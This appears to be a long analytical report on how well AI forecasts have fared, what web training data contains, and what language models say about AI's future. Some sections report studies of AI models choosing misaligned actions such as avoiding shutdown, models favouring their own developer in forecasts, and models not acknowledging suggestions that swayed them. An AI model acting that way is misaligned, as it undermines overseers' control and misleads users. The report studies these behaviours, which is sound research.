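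*AI 2027* is a story with no stated probabilities, so it can't receive a Brier score. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, instead compared the pace of real progress with the pace in the scenario. If the scenario has a benchmark reaching some level after ten months and the real benchmark takes twenty, progress is running at 50% of the predicted pace. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) put the overall pace at about 65%, and in July Lifland and Kokotajlo raised the estimate to about 75%. Todd gives a range of 70% to 90%.

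The 65% figure comes from grouping the predictions into categories. Taken individually, the predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but Lifland and Kokotajlo consider these two figures less reliable.

AI 2027, published in April 2025, has AI begin to transform AI research at the start of 2027, 21 months later. At 65% of that pace, this would take about 32 months and happen in late 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected slower growth in computing power and staff to delay it further, to about mid-2028.

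The scenario, widely regarded as extreme, overestimated progress on a coding benchmark but underestimated AI companies' revenue. It predicted that AI would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, and the best real score was 74.5%. It predicted that OpenAI's annualised revenue would be $18 billion by the end of 2025, slightly below the actual figure of about $20 billion. For September 2026, it predicted revenue of $38 billion for the largest AI company, while Anthropic was earning around $65 billion, according to Todd.

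The authors graded their own work, but they published the predictions and results in a spreadsheet that others can check. One category, how much AI speeds up AI research, is especially hard for outsiders to verify. For this category, the authors compared the scenario with their own estimates, which they had since lowered. The AI Digest survey provides an independent comparison for some of the group's forecasts. Jonas Vollmer, Thomas Larsen and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project finished 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413. Their worst results came from expecting too much progress on SWE-bench and RE-Bench.

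Kokotajlo had made earlier predictions in *What 2026 Looks Like*, a 2021 story about the following five years. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) finds that the story's technical predictions mostly came true. Kokotajlo had foreseen that text predictors would become chatbots, then write notes to themselves while reasoning, and then act as agents. The political and cultural predictions mostly failed. AI propaganda grew less than Kokotajlo feared, and the internet didn't split into separate ideological versions. Nardo sees the same pattern in *AI 2027*, which predicted that China would centralise its AI laboratories by mid-2026, but DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete with one another.

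### Executives, sceptics and older predictions

Most public predictions about AI never enter a tournament, so someone else has to choose them and decide how to grade them. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) does this for what its editors consider the loudest public claims. The issue of 4 September 2026 listed 11 predictions, of which five had settled. One came true and four missed:

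- Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, predicted in 2016 that AI would outperform radiologists within five years.
- Dario Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of code by 2025.
- Elon Musk predicted that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.
- Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, predicted that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.

The successful prediction was that AI would win a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, made it in a bet with the researcher Paul Christiano. The tournament's superforecasters had given the same event a 2.3% chance.

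The list of claims is small and changes over time. The August issue of the AI Forecast Ledger had 12 predictions, but one of them, about AI agents earning revenue, no longer appeared in September. Between the two issues, the editors also changed the status of the futurist Ray Kurzweil's prediction that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029 from "pending" to "on track", though it remains open.

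Sceptical predictions that have been settled are harder to find. The ledger includes one by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, that human-level AI is about a decade away, which is also still open. Marcus called someone else's forecast "pure fantasy" but gave no date or probability of his own. Many people who call AI progress hype say nothing specific enough to check, so they avoid the kind of public failure that Musk and Altman had.

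The annual State of AI Report (2026), written by investors, publishes forecasts for the next twelve months and grades them a year later. Of its 69 graded predictions, 33 were hits, 13 were partial hits and 23 were misses. The ten made in 2025 produced only two hits, five partial hits and three misses. The report notes that these figures shouldn't be compared to a coin flip, because most of its predictions concern unusual events, such as the collapse of a particular acquisition. Someone who always predicted that nothing unusual would happen could score well and be of little use. But the predictions don't include probabilities, so readers can't tell how unlikely the investors thought each event was.

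Earlier surveys also show that forecasts can be about right overall and still contain an important mistake. In 2016, 352 AI researchers forecast when AI would reach 32 milestones. In 2023, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judged their timing about right overall. Yet Piper, who co-drafted a review of the same period, found that the progress of language models in 2022 and 2023 had surprised most researchers and superforecasters. Both can be correct, since a survey's early and late errors can cancel out across 32 milestones even if language models arrive sooner than expected.

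### Why Todd and the ledger disagree

Todd concludes that superforecasters and the general public underestimated recent progress most, and that AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were the main group to overestimate it, and only by a little. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they predicted within six months tended to happen within six to 18 months. The ledger gives a very different impression of the same leaders, since its settled claims by Amodei, Musk and Altman all missed.

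The choice of claims explains some of the difference. Highly publicized predictions are likely to be more extreme than a leader's ordinary statements, and predictions with short deadlines can be checked sooner. If a leader predicted one thing for 2025 and something more modest for 2030, only the 2025 prediction can be scored so far. Five results are also too few to estimate a success rate reliably. A forecaster who is right half the time would have about a 19% chance of getting at most one of five independent predictions right.

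The two scorecards also treat lateness differently. Todd's conclusion depends on how many years off a forecast was, while the ledger checks whether the event happened by the deadline. Suppose an executive predicts a breakthrough by the end of 2025, a survey of researchers puts it in 2054, and it happens in June 2026. The ledger would mark the executive wrong and might never have included the survey, although the executive was off by six months and the survey by 28 years.

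Both methods have weaknesses. Marking a near miss and a wild guess as equally wrong loses useful information. But allowing up to 18 months for a six-month prediction triples the deadline, and Todd chose that allowance after seeing the results. A business that hired or dismissed staff based on the original date would have had good reason to complain. Measuring how far off a prediction was also doesn't help with Musk's claim, because that claim has no agreed test.

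The remaining difference is between what AI can do and what changes as a result. Todd's comparisons rely heavily on benchmarks and revenue, where progress was fast, while two of the ledger's four misses concern work. Hinton said that AI would do better than radiologists and that people should stop training radiologists. The ledger judges this claim by whether AI had displaced radiologists by about 2021, but their number in the United States rose by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023. This settles the question about jobs but is much weaker evidence of how well AI reads scans, which would need a separate test.

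Altman's prediction about agents "joining the workforce" is similar. Lifland and Kokotajlo found that general-purpose agents struggled to attract widespread use in 2025, but specialised coding agents did much better. By September, Anthropic's Claude Code was earning revenue at an annual rate of more than $500 million. Whether that fulfils the prediction depends on what "joining the workforce" means, which should have been defined beforehand.

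Suleyman's forecast that AI would take over most office tasks within 12 to 18 months has all these difficulties. Todd's finding is a reason not to dismiss the forecast just because Microsoft would gain from it. But the finding is weaker evidence for the timeline than for the claim that AI will take over more office tasks, and weaker still for the idea that most office workers would then lose their jobs.

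### Accountability and accuracy

The superforecasters' methods still have value despite their poor record on AI. They gave probabilities for defined events, so the Forecasting Research Institute could measure and publish their errors. But this accountability can't ensure that forecasters have recognised a change in the trend, particularly when their past success came from questions on which rapid change was rare.

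Visible mistakes can lead to better forecasts. Todd says his forecasts became more accurate after he corrected two mistakes at the end of 2025. The first was to assume that progress would fall about halfway between the slower trend before 2024 and the faster one that followed, when it continued on the faster one. The second was to treat early growth in benchmark scores as linear rather than proportional. If a score doubles from 2% to 4% in one period, proportional growth would take it from 10% to 20% in a similar period, not from 10% to 12%.

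LEAP's members have also changed their views. In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked them how large AI's impact was likely to be by 2040, repeating a question from nine months earlier. The question used a ten-level scale, with electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose by 0.20 levels and the superforecasters' by 0.39. Superforecasters now expect some milestones sooner than the experts do. For example, their median date for AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success is 2028, compared with 2030 for the experts. A language model that had learned to treat superforecasters as the group expecting the slowest progress would be out of date on this question.

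Sarma and colleagues note that between two surveys of AI researchers only a year apart, the median date for the full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116. This 48-year shift suggests that neither date deserves much confidence, even though both came from specialists.

Short-term success also cannot settle the longer-term disputes. Among participants in the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on the resolved questions and views on the risks facing humanity by 2100. Some of the tournament's longer questions will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then affirm that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and specialists gave it 9%.

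A model that answers questions about AI's future therefore shouldn't discount all bold claims equally, or trust all forecasters with scored predictions equally. If someone asks about next year's benchmark scores, the model should say that recent expert medians have often been too low. If someone asks about unemployment, the same record gives the model little reason to move its estimate towards an executive's predicted date, because forecasters who expected no large effect by 2026 have so far been right.

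## What models learn from a web with more promotion than forecasts

A language model can favour forecasters with good records only if its training contained some sign of whose predictions came true. Such signs are harder to learn if promotion heavily outnumbers forecasting in the training text. Promotion probably does heavily outnumber forecasting on the web, though counts of web text only partly support this, and developers don't train on the web as it stands.

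### What the training text contains

Most pretraining text comes from Common Crawl, an open archive of web pages. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) sorted 200 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from this archive into 24 types of page, after removing duplicates and obvious clutter. A large language model labelled a set of examples, and a much smaller model trained on those labels classified the rest. Where the large model was confident, the small one chose the same type about 92% of the time.

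Product pages, organisations' announcements and "about" pages, and spam or advertisements together made up 18.8% of the text. Academic writing made up 2.7%, about a seventh as much. These figures are only a rough guide to promotion and forecasting, because the announcements include those of universities and government agencies, and few academic papers forecast anything. There is also no category for predictions, so Mustafa Suleyman's interview about office work would probably count as a transcript, alongside court hearings and podcasts.

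Another large collection of English web text has a similar mix. *Register Always Matters* (Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues, 2025) reports about 421 billion tokens from advertisements and commercial sites, 404 billion from news and 416 billion from opinionated writing. A page can have several labels, so these figures overlap and don't give each category's share of the collection, but commercial text is about as plentiful as news.

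Only some of this text concerns AI. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, searched their training data with a long list of keywords and flagged 9.3% of it. They designed the list to miss as little as possible, so it also caught technical papers and stories about dangerous robots. But the filter flagged a page for the word "AI" only if the page also contained a negative word such as "kills" or "manipulates", so it could have missed a cheerful advertisement for AI software.

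These three studies make it likely that promotional claims about AI outnumber accountable forecasts in raw web text, but they don't give a ratio because they counted pages and keywords, not predictions.

### What quality filters keep

Developers usually score web pages for quality and train models on the highest-scoring ones. Wettig and colleagues examined two filters that do this. FineWeb-Edu is a small model trained to predict a larger model's ratings of how educational a page is. DCLM-fasttext uses pairs of neighbouring words to score how closely a page resembles a reference collection, which consists mostly of conversations with GPT-4. The table gives the percentage of text from selected types of page before and after each filter.

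| Type of page | Before filtering | After FineWeb-Edu | After DCLM-fasttext |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal blogs | 22.9 | 16.2 | 26.0 |
| Product pages | 11.5 | 4.1 | 2.8 |
| News articles | 9.0 | 6.7 | 3.9 |
| Comment sections and discussion forums | 8.3 | 4.4 | 12.4 |
| Encyclopedia-style articles | 3.6 | 15.2 | 6.9 |
| Organisations' announcements | 3.4 | 2.6 | 0.6 |
| Academic writing | 2.7 | 9.7 | 4.9 |
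| Interviews and other transcripts | 2.5 | 1.7 | 5.1 |
| Spam and short advertisements | 2.2 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| Organisations' "about" pages | 1.7 | 1.4 | 0.3 |

Both filters remove most of the imbalance between commercial and academic pages. The four commercial types fall from 18.8% of the text to 8.6% under FineWeb-Edu and 5.1% under DCLM-fasttext, close to the share of academic writing in each case. The filtered text used to train a model therefore contains a much smaller share of obvious advertising than the web a person browses.

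Less obvious promotion may still pass both filters, because neither checks whether a page's claims are true or whether its author's past predictions came true. A software vendor's guide to "the future of office work" may define its terms and explain clearly, step by step, how AI agents work, so it could score well for educational value even if its predicted dates have no basis. Wettig and colleagues didn't test this, but they warn in their labelling instructions that an organisation's page about itself can look like an encyclopedia article while containing unverified self-promotion. DCLM-fasttext also doubles the share of transcripts, where many executives' predictions appear.

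Developers judge filters largely by how well the resulting models do on standard tests. Myntti and colleagues trained a series of small models, most of them on a single kind of web text, and gave them nine tests of common sense, science and general knowledge, none of which included questions about the future. The model trained on advertisements and commercial sites was among the three weakest. News also did badly, while opinion pieces produced one of the better models and improved results when added to a mixture of instructions and descriptions. A developer who followed these results would cut advertisements, but would also cut news reports and keep opinion blogs, where many unaccountable predictions appear.

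### Common claims and rare ones

During pretraining, the model receives a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training software then adjusts the model's parameters slightly to reduce a penalty of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually follows.

Suppose 100 passages contain the words "AI will do most office work by", and 90 continue with "2027" and 10 with "2050". If the model can't distinguish the passages and gives "2027" a probability of p and "2050" a probability of 1 − p, its average penalty is −0.9 log p − 0.1 log(1 − p). Like the Brier score, this penalty is lowest on average when the probability matches the actual frequency, here p = 0.9, so training pushes the model towards the claim's frequency in the text. The model learns to predict what a writer will put next, and it can be perfectly calibrated at that while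 being poor at predicting when AI will do most office work.

In practice, the passages usually differ in ways that help the model tell them apart. If the 90 come from product pages and the 10 from reports on surveys, the model can lower its penalty further by learning to continue each kind differently. It can then give either date. Pretraining alone doesn't determine which one a user will get by asking a plain question, though the more common date has an advantage.

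A model may also not retain information that is rare in its training data. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on invented biographies and measured how many facts they could store. Models trained on each fact 1,000 times stored about two bits of information per parameter, while those trained on each fact 100 times stored about one. This may put accountable forecasts at a disadvantage to slogans, which can stay the same for years, because forecasters revise their numbers and each version appears in fewer places.

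The same experiments tested what happens when useful text is mixed with junk. One-eighth of the text described people who each appeared 100 times. The rest was junk describing 100 million other people, most of whom appeared no more than once. The model's capacity for the useful facts fell by a factor of 20. It didn't fall when the junk repeatedly described only 1,000 people, so the loss came from the junk's variety.

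That result suggests that a few slogans on thousands of websites wouldn't stop a model from learning the forecasts as well. However, the biographies never contradicted one another, so the experiment doesn't show what a model does when the repeated text gives 2027 and the rare text gives 2050.

### Learning which sources to rely on

Allen-Zhu and Li also found a way to reduce the harm from junk data. When they put the same special token in front of every useful biography, the loss shrank from a factor of 20 to a factor of two, even though nobody had told the model what the token meant. They suggest that a web address such as wikipedia.org could serve the same purpose in real training data. In this experiment, though, all the people were invented, and "useful" text meant text whose facts came up often. A press release that a company placed on hundreds of sites would also fit that definition.

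A test of reliability needs some statements that other evidence contradicts. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, built such a test from facts about famous people. They replaced each name with a random string, so that Cleopatra might become "xyz", and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on questions and answers about these strings, along with statements about who each string stood for. Every statement began with one of two meaningless tags. The stated identity always fitted the answers when the statement had the first tag (if "xyz" was said to be Cleopatra, the answers described a queen) and never fitted them when it had the second.

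The researchers then trained the model on statements about new strings. These statements had the same two tags, but the training data included no questions that could confirm or contradict them. When the researchers tested the model on the new strings, its answers reflected the statements with the reliable tag more than those with the unreliable one. The model had learned in the first round how much to rely on statements with each tag, and this affected what it learned in the second.

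The effect was small, and it appeared only in models with at least a billion parameters. It also disappeared when each tag was right half the time. When one tag was right 95% of the time and the other was wrong 95% of the time, the model absorbed the reliable tag's occasional false statements more than the unreliable tag's occasional true ones. In one test, the model learned more from a tag it had never seen than from the reliable one, which Krasheninnikov and colleagues couldn't explain. They worked with artificial data and mostly with models that had already finished pretraining, so the size of the effect in ordinary pretraining is unknown.

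Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) used conditions closer to ordinary training in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*. For the first 90% of training, they put each web page's site name in front of its text. For the last 10%, they left the names out so the model could work without them. A model with 1.6 billion parameters did as well on ten standard tests as one trained normally on 50% more text. Scrambled site names also worked, which suggests the names help mainly by showing which pages belong together.

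Naming a site before the question then changed the model's answers. With factmonster.com, a trivia site, it scored 60.9% on a common-sense test. With 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts, it scored 53.6%, and with no site name 54.7%. The model had evidently learned that the two sites contain different kinds of text, but it didn't answer like the better source by default, since its score without a site name was much closer to the 4chan result.

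Later work has narrowed down which labels help. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), full web addresses let a model match normal training with 40% less text, but quality scores and broad labels for topic or format made no noticeable difference. *Beyond URLs* (2025) likewise found that only detailed labels speed up training. If this holds for forecasts, a label such as "expert survey" would help less than one that names the specific survey.

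In experiments with artificial grammars, *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found that training with source labels improved performance on long prompts but not on short ones. A model trained with labels gets less practice at inferring the kind of text from a few words. This result applies directly to people who type one-line questions into a chatbot, such as "When will AI do most office work?"

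### Why forecasts are a hard case

In the experiment with tags, the model could learn which source was reliable because the training data also contained the correct answers. Text that ends in 2026 doesn't contain the outcome of a forecast about 2030. The model can only compare the forecast with other predictions, so a source that repeats a popular view will look reliable whether or not the view is right. Krasheninnikov and colleagues raise a similar worry about conspiracy theories and common misunderstandings, which are so widespread that they can appear to confirm one another.

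Eric Schmidt's forecast about unsolved mathematics shows how this could go wrong. Training text that ended in mid-2026 would include Gary Marcus and the survey of AI researchers contradicting the forecast, but not the Navier–Stokes solution that later supported it.

Even when the outcome is in the training text, it is usually in a different document from the prediction, so the model has to connect the two. Such connections are fragile. In the experiment with tags, the model learned to favour the reliable source when the famous person's name came last in the statement, but the effect mostly vanished with other word orders.

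Probabilities make the task even harder because a single outcome can't show whether a forecaster is well calibrated. The model would have to combine evidence from many forecasts. A claim like "AI will do this by 2025" is much easier to check against later text, so blunt claims may leave a clearer record in training data than careful ones.

Web addresses don't solve this, because they identify the publisher and not the speaker. The Financial Times reported Suleyman's prediction accurately. A model that learned to rely on the newspaper's reporting could come to rely on the prediction too, even though accurate reporting doesn't make a prediction reliable.

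Finally, what a model learns about which forecasters are reliable may already be out of date. A model that had learned the superforecasters' general record perfectly would have given too much weight to their forecasts on AI benchmarks.

### Text about AI and text by AI

Training text about AI can also change how a model behaves. Tice and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, varying only what the training text contained about AI. They described situations to each model, told it it was an AI assistant, and asked it to choose between two actions. One action was "misaligned", meaning it served the AI's own ends against its developers' wishes, for example by avoiding shutdown. Some situations came from *AI 2027*.

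| Training text | Misaligned choices, topics covered by the added documents | Misaligned choices, other topics |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The added documents made up only about 1% of the text. Quantity was a poor guide to influence, since equal amounts of the two kinds moved the result by 6 points in one direction and 36 in the other. Adding the well-behaved examples only in the last tenth of training achieved most of the benefit. After further training as a chatbot, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with the well-behaved examples still chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model.

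This evidence concerns models' choices in invented situations, not their beliefs. Tice and colleagues didn't ask any model when AI would reach a milestone, and they wrote thousands of documents for each situation on the main test, far more than any real forecast receives. Still, their results make it unsafe to infer a model's view of AI's future from the balance of promotion and forecasts in its training text. A small amount of well-chosen text, especially late in training, might outweigh a large amount of promotion.

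Language models wrote all of those added documents, about 11 billion tokens, so the experiment also shows that one model's output can shape another's behaviour. The researchers added that text deliberately, but text that models write for websites can also enter training data unintentionally, and some filters may make this more likely. DCLM-fasttext selects pages that resemble conversations with GPT-4, so it probably favours marketing copy drafted by a chatbot over the same message in a salesperson's own words.

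Some machine-written text makes poor training data. Myntti and colleagues counted 306 billion tokens of machine translation in their collection, and the model they trained on those translations was among the weakest. But clumsy translation is easier to filter out than fluent prose. Neither study measured how much of the web's writing about AI's future now comes from models.

Copies of a mistake about a forecast can look like independent confirmation. If models repeat the RAND review's mistaken wording of the 2047 milestone on a dozen websites, a later model will encounter a dozen sources that contradict the original survey, even though none of them drew on it directly.

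## What models say about AI's future when given no sources

Researchers can test what a model learned about AI's future in training by asking it questions with web search off and no documents in its input. They have asked models how likely AI is to end in catastrophe, whether AGI will arrive by 2035 and whether the "AI bubble" will burst. Nobody can check those answers yet, so in other experiments researchers ask about salaries and degrees in AI, for which official records exist.

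### A question that divides researchers but not models

Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models from 33 developers how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Kauk took the question word for word from the survey by Grace and colleagues. Each model also gave a range that it was 90% confident contained the probability, chose the most likely cause from a list of four, and briefly explained its answer. Kauk ran every query five times and averaged the results.

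| | 241 models, November 2026 | 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 10.0% | 5% |
| Mean | 10.2% | 16.2% |
| Middle 90% of answers | 3.5% to 15.8% | 0% to 70% |
| Standard deviation | 4.6 points | 23.0 points |

The standard deviation measures how far answers typically lie from their mean, so the researchers' answers varied five times as much as the models'. The comparison is a little unfair because each model's answer is an average of five replies, which reduces variation, while each researcher answered once. Judging by the reliability figures Kauk reports, single replies would vary about a quarter more, still far less than the researchers' answers. The researchers also answered three years earlier, and some have probably changed their minds.

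Newer models agreed even more closely, but their estimates were no higher or lower. The standard deviation was 5.5 points among models released before 5 March 2026 and 3.4 points among later ones. More expensive models gave higher estimates. After adjusting for age and other features, a typical model's estimate rose from 7.0% at $0.03 per million input tokens to 13.2% at $16. More reasoning hardly changed the estimates, but at the maximum setting it raised the top of the models' ranges by 2.7 points. The models also agreed about the cause, with loss of control over AI accounting for 88% of answers, far ahead of competition, careless organisations and deliberate misuse.

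Someone who asks three chatbots this question will probably get similar numbers and could easily mistake them for independent opinions. Kauk warns that AI systems may convey a consensus that doesn't exist among people.

### Where the 10% might come from

Kauk thinks the models are unlikely to have reached this figure independently, and suggests that it reflects an average of what people have written, shaped by later training. The models' explanations are only a small clue to this. About 18% of them contained a word such as "survey", "expert", "researcher" or "forecaster", but this count doesn't separate forecasters with a track record from researchers without one, and it would include explanations that disagreed with the experts. The other 82% may also have been influenced by such sources, because Zhou and colleagues found that most large systems rarely acknowledged a suggestion that had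 changed their answer.

The 10% figure is easy to find in print. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) summarises the Grace survey by reporting that between 37.8% and 51.4% of researchers saw at least a 10% chance of consequences as serious as human extinction. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes public alarm that September over estimates of "10%, 20%, sometimes far higher". Most of the models were trained before that article appeared, but the debate it describes was already well established. The survey summary uses 10% as a threshold, not as anyone's best estimate, but a model that had only learned to associate the number with the topic could still offer it as one.

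If the models' answers come from published figures, they aren't simply copied from the best-known survey, because its median on this question was 5% and its mean was 16.2%. The answers don't clearly match any one group of forecasters either. Kauk notes that superforecasters' and specialists' estimates of this risk have differed by roughly a factor of ten. It isn't obvious which group's estimates a model should favour, since no forecast of human extinction has a useful resolution date, and forecasters' short-term accuracy in the 2022 tournament was almost unrelated to their views on long-term risk. The experiment is therefore a good way to measure models' default answers, but it reveals little about whether they favour the better source.

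Kauk also considers whether the more capable models might base their estimates partly on knowledge of their own abilities. That would fit the higher estimates from expensive models, but differences in training could produce the same pattern. Kauk suggests testing whether the estimates persist in models trained on text that excludes published estimates.

Models can give a very different number, or none, depending on how they are questioned. Kauk used a single English prompt that required a probability. In an older anecdote, *Claude estimates 30-50% likelihood x-risk*, a guided conversation led Claude to the much higher range in the title. When the user started a new session with an excerpt from that conversation, Claude wouldn't give a number.

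### Dates for AGI

No study on this scale appears to exist for the date of AGI. Informal polls suggest that models' dates depend heavily on the options they are given. The AI software company Opper staged a discussion, *AI Roundtable Debate · 4 models*, in which Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.1 Fast all settled on 2029–2032. But in Opper's *AI Roundtable Poll · 6 models*, where the options included 10 years and 50 years, Claude Opus 4.6 chose "within 50 years" and called the 10-year option overconfident. This conflicts with its answer in the debate, since 2029–2032 is well within ten years.

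In Opper's *AI Roundtable Debate · 5 models*, one model mixed accountable forecasts with promotion. It supported 2030 by citing a Metaculus median of about 2031 alongside Dario Amodei's prediction of 2026–2028 and Sam Altman's of the late 2020s. It treated their rough agreement as evidence for the date, without mentioning that Metaculus scores its forecasters or that Amodei and Altman run companies that sell AI. The sources may not be independent, since Metaculus forecasters can read the executives' predictions. Another model, GLM 5, kept to 2040. These are single conversations, and the models may have had access to web search, so they illustrate the problem but don't show how common it is.

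*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) gives a more carefully documented example, including much of Claude Opus 4.8's written reasoning about one forecast. Claude was asked how likely AGI is to arrive before 2035, mainly through scaling and refining language models. It listed the views of Metaculus, prediction markets, the leaders of AI companies and sceptics such as Gary Marcus, whose post was part of the question. It then estimated a chance of about 45% that AGI would arrive by 2035, and about 65% that language models would be the main route if AGI did arrive. Multiplying these gives about 29%, and Claude answered 30%.

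This is a sensible way to break up the question, and the list covers a good range of opinion. But the published reasoning includes no comparison of the sources' past accuracy, no mention that some have products to sell, and no explanation of how the list led to 45%. Written reasoning can leave out real influences, so Claude may have weighted the sources in a way the text doesn't show.

### A lean towards AI

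Estimates that can be checked are better evidence of bias. In *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) ran three experiments on 11 models. The models had no search or other tools, and their reasoning was turned off or kept to a minimum where the developer allowed it.

Trabelsi and colleagues began with 100 requests for advice about investments, fields of study, careers and start-ups, such as "What are the top 5 investment sectors right now?". None of the prompts mentioned AI. Something related to AI appeared in 75% of the lists, usually at the top. It featured in nearly every list of start-up ideas and fields of study, but in only 41% of the investment lists. They call this prominence rather than bias, because nobody knows how often AI ought to appear. Asking for the "top" options "right now" may also favour a fashionable subject.

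The salary experiment compared models' estimates with salaries in records that US employers file when they apply to hire certain foreign workers. The researchers paired 1,002 jobs whose titles suggested AI work with 1,002 whose titles didn't, matching them by occupation, state, industry, year, full-time status and wage level. The models estimated each salary from the job title and most of these details. On average, they overestimated salaries by 11.0% for AI jobs and 3.5% for the others, a difference of about 7.5 percentage points. The difference was in the same direction for all 11 models, ranging from 4.6 to 18.9 points.

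To isolate the effect of the title, the researchers swapped the two titles in 495 of these pairs and left the other details unchanged. An AI title raised the predicted salary by 10.2%. In the records, the AI jobs in these pairs paid only 2.7% more than their partners, so the models overestimated the relative pay of AI jobs by about 7% (1.102 / 1.027 ≈ 1.073).

The comparison may be flawed, though, because the official figure is the prevailing wage, a standard rate for that type of job, and employers can pay more. If they tend to pay people with AI titles well above that rate, a model that had correctly learned their actual pay would look biased. The experiment shows that AI titles raise models' estimates, but it is weaker evidence that those estimates are wrong.

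The experiment on education avoids this difficulty because it compares models' estimates with actual counts. Models estimated how many degrees and other credentials US college programmes had awarded in a year, for 304 annual records from AI programmes and 304 from related fields such as computer science and cybersecurity. Many programmes had awarded none, so the experiment defined error as log((1 + estimate) / (1 + actual count)), which can be calculated even when the count is zero. If a model estimates 19 awards and the programme made 9, the error is log(20/10), an overestimate by a factor of about two.

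By this measure, the models overestimated AI programmes 28% more than related programmes (95% confidence interval 13% to 46%). Every model again overestimated the AI programmes more. The gap fell to about 15% among programmes with a record for the previous year, which the models could use as a starting point. That result only just reached the usual threshold for significance, but it suggests that including a relevant number in the prompt narrows the gap.

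None of these experiments asked for a forecast. A model that overestimates how many people are graduating in AI could still give a reasonable date for the automation of office work. But the bias is in the same direction as promotional writing, and it appears even when the prompt contains none.

### Whether models are optimistic in general

A model that overestimates AI might overestimate the chances of any venture. Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, looked for this general bias in 16 models. They wrote 60 everyday scenarios, including ones about health, business and exams, and asked separately for the probability of success and the probability of failure. Their score is the stated probability of success minus the probability of success implied by the failure answer, in percentage points. They interpret a positive score as optimism. Fourteen models had positive scores, from 4.2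 to 16.6, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored −5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored −7.7.

However, the score doesn't measure optimism. It equals s + f − 100, so swapping the answers for success and failure leaves it unchanged. A model that gives 60% for both scores +20, although it rates the two outcomes equally likely. A model that gives 80% for success and 20% for failure when the true chances are 60% and 40% is plainly optimistic, but it scores zero. In Cho and Koshiyama's opening example, a model gives a start-up a 70% chance of success and a 15% chance of failure. Their formula gives it −15, which they would classify as pessimistic.

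A positive score means that the two probabilities add up to more than 100%. Fourteen models therefore tended to overestimate the probability of whichever outcome the question named, while the two Claude models tended to underestimate it. GPT-5.4 scored +10, so its probabilities for success and failure added up to about 110% on average. If this carries over to questions about AI, asking whether AI will do most office work by 2030 could produce a different forecast from asking whether it won't.

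The inconsistency disappeared when the scenario stated a base rate, meaning how often the outcome usually happens. For example, when the models were told that a programme accepts 25% of applicants, they repeated that figure. This shows that they can copy a probability from the prompt, but not that they can judge whether it is sound. AGI has no base rate, so a user would have to supply somebody's forecast instead. The experiment doesn't show whether a model would copy a software vendor's figure as readily.

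Replacing an unfavourable sentence in a scenario with a favourable one, such as giving a founder ten years of experience instead of none, moved the average estimate by about 21 points for GPT-5.4 and 26 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A warning that AI systems are often too optimistic lowered GPT-5.4's average estimate by only 3.6 points. Mentioning a little good news about AI before asking for a forecast might therefore change the answer more than asking the model to guard against bias.

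### A lean towards the model's maker

AI companies make many of the boldest predictions about AI and also train the models that people ask about those predictions. Betley and colleagues tested whether models give more favourable forecasts when a question mentions their own maker. They call the wider problem *value leakage*, where preferences a model shows elsewhere affect its answer in a way the user wouldn't want.

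In the AI Bubble task, the user is considering an investment in an AI company and asks how likely the AI bubble is to burst within five years. The researchers changed only the company's name, using Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, DeepSeek and xAI. A lower probability makes the investment look better. In AGI Tweet, the user shares a post by Gary Marcus that argues language models won't lead to AGI and tags one of the same six companies. The user then asks how likely language models are to produce AGI, from any company, within about ten years. Here a higher probability is better for AI companies.

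For both tasks, they used three wordings and collected 1,000 answers from each model for every combination of wording and company. The table shows how many percentage points the average estimate changed when the question named the model's maker instead of another company, with the range across the three wordings in brackets.

| Model | AI Bubble (negative favours the maker) | AGI Tweet (positive favours the maker) |
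|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −6.5 (−8.1 to −5.0) | +3.2 (+1.4 to +6.0) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −3.2 (−4.9 to −1.1) | +2.8 (+1.3 to +4.5) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −2.3 (−3.7 to −0.1) | +0.8 (−0.3 to +2.4) |
| GPT-5.5 | +0.1 (−0.7 to +1.0) | −0.2 (−1.2 to +1.0) |
| GPT-5.4 | −0.1 (−0.7 to +0.6) | −0.3 (−1.0 to +0.3) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +1.2 (+0.5 to +1.7) | −3.9 (−9.7 to +0.4) |

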